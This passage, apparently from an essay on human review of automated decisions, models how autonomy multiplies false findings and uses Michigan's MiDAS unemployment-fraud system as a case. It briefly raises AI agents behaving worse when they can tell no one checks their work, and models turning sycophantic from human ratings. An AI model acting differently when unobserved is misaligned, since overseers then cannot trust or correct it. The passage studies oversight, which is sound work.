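Here n is the number of decisions, m is the share that misalignment makes wrong, c is the share of those that reviewers catch in time, and h is the average harm from each one that gets through. Suppose an agency's staff can review 10,000 cases a year, 5% of the system's findings are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of these. That leaves 300 false findings. If the agency drops review and processes 200,000 cases, it makes 10,000 false findings, about 33 times as many, although m is still 5%. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of cases. Because reviewers are slow, requiring review limits how many people a bad rule can affect, even when reviewers are poor at spotting errors.

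Autonomy can also raise h, because errors do more harm the longer they go uncorrected. A false accusation causes a claimant some worry if an employee withdraws it the next day, but if it stands for two years, the claimant may have lost a tax refund or a house by then.

The share of wrong decisions might also change once a system learns from its own results. If an agency stored unreviewed fraud findings as confirmed fraud and trained a new model on them, the model would learn to predict whom the old system accused. Reviewers could prevent this by correcting the labels, though only if they disagreed with the computer often enough. But human review can also create a bad training target, as it does when models trained on human ratings become sycophantic.

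There is less evidence about AI agents. Yu, Carroll and Bentley compared language models with and without a tool for transferring money in a simulated bank, but no person approved transfers in either condition, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of human review. An agent might also behave worse if it could tell that nobody would check its work, a possibility that doesn't arise with a credit score.

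The best evidence that autonomy can make misalignment more likely comes from the design of MiDAS. Unlike Michigan's older questionnaire, the new one did not tell claimants what the agency suspected or warn them that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency designed the new form's multiple-choice answers so that MiDAS could process them automatically. The plan to decide cases without people therefore helped replace a question about claimants' intent with one about which boxes they ticked. Adding reviewers afterward would not have corrected this, because the employees who handled cases followed the same rule. But an agency that expected its examiners to judge each case would have had less reason to write such a questionnaire.
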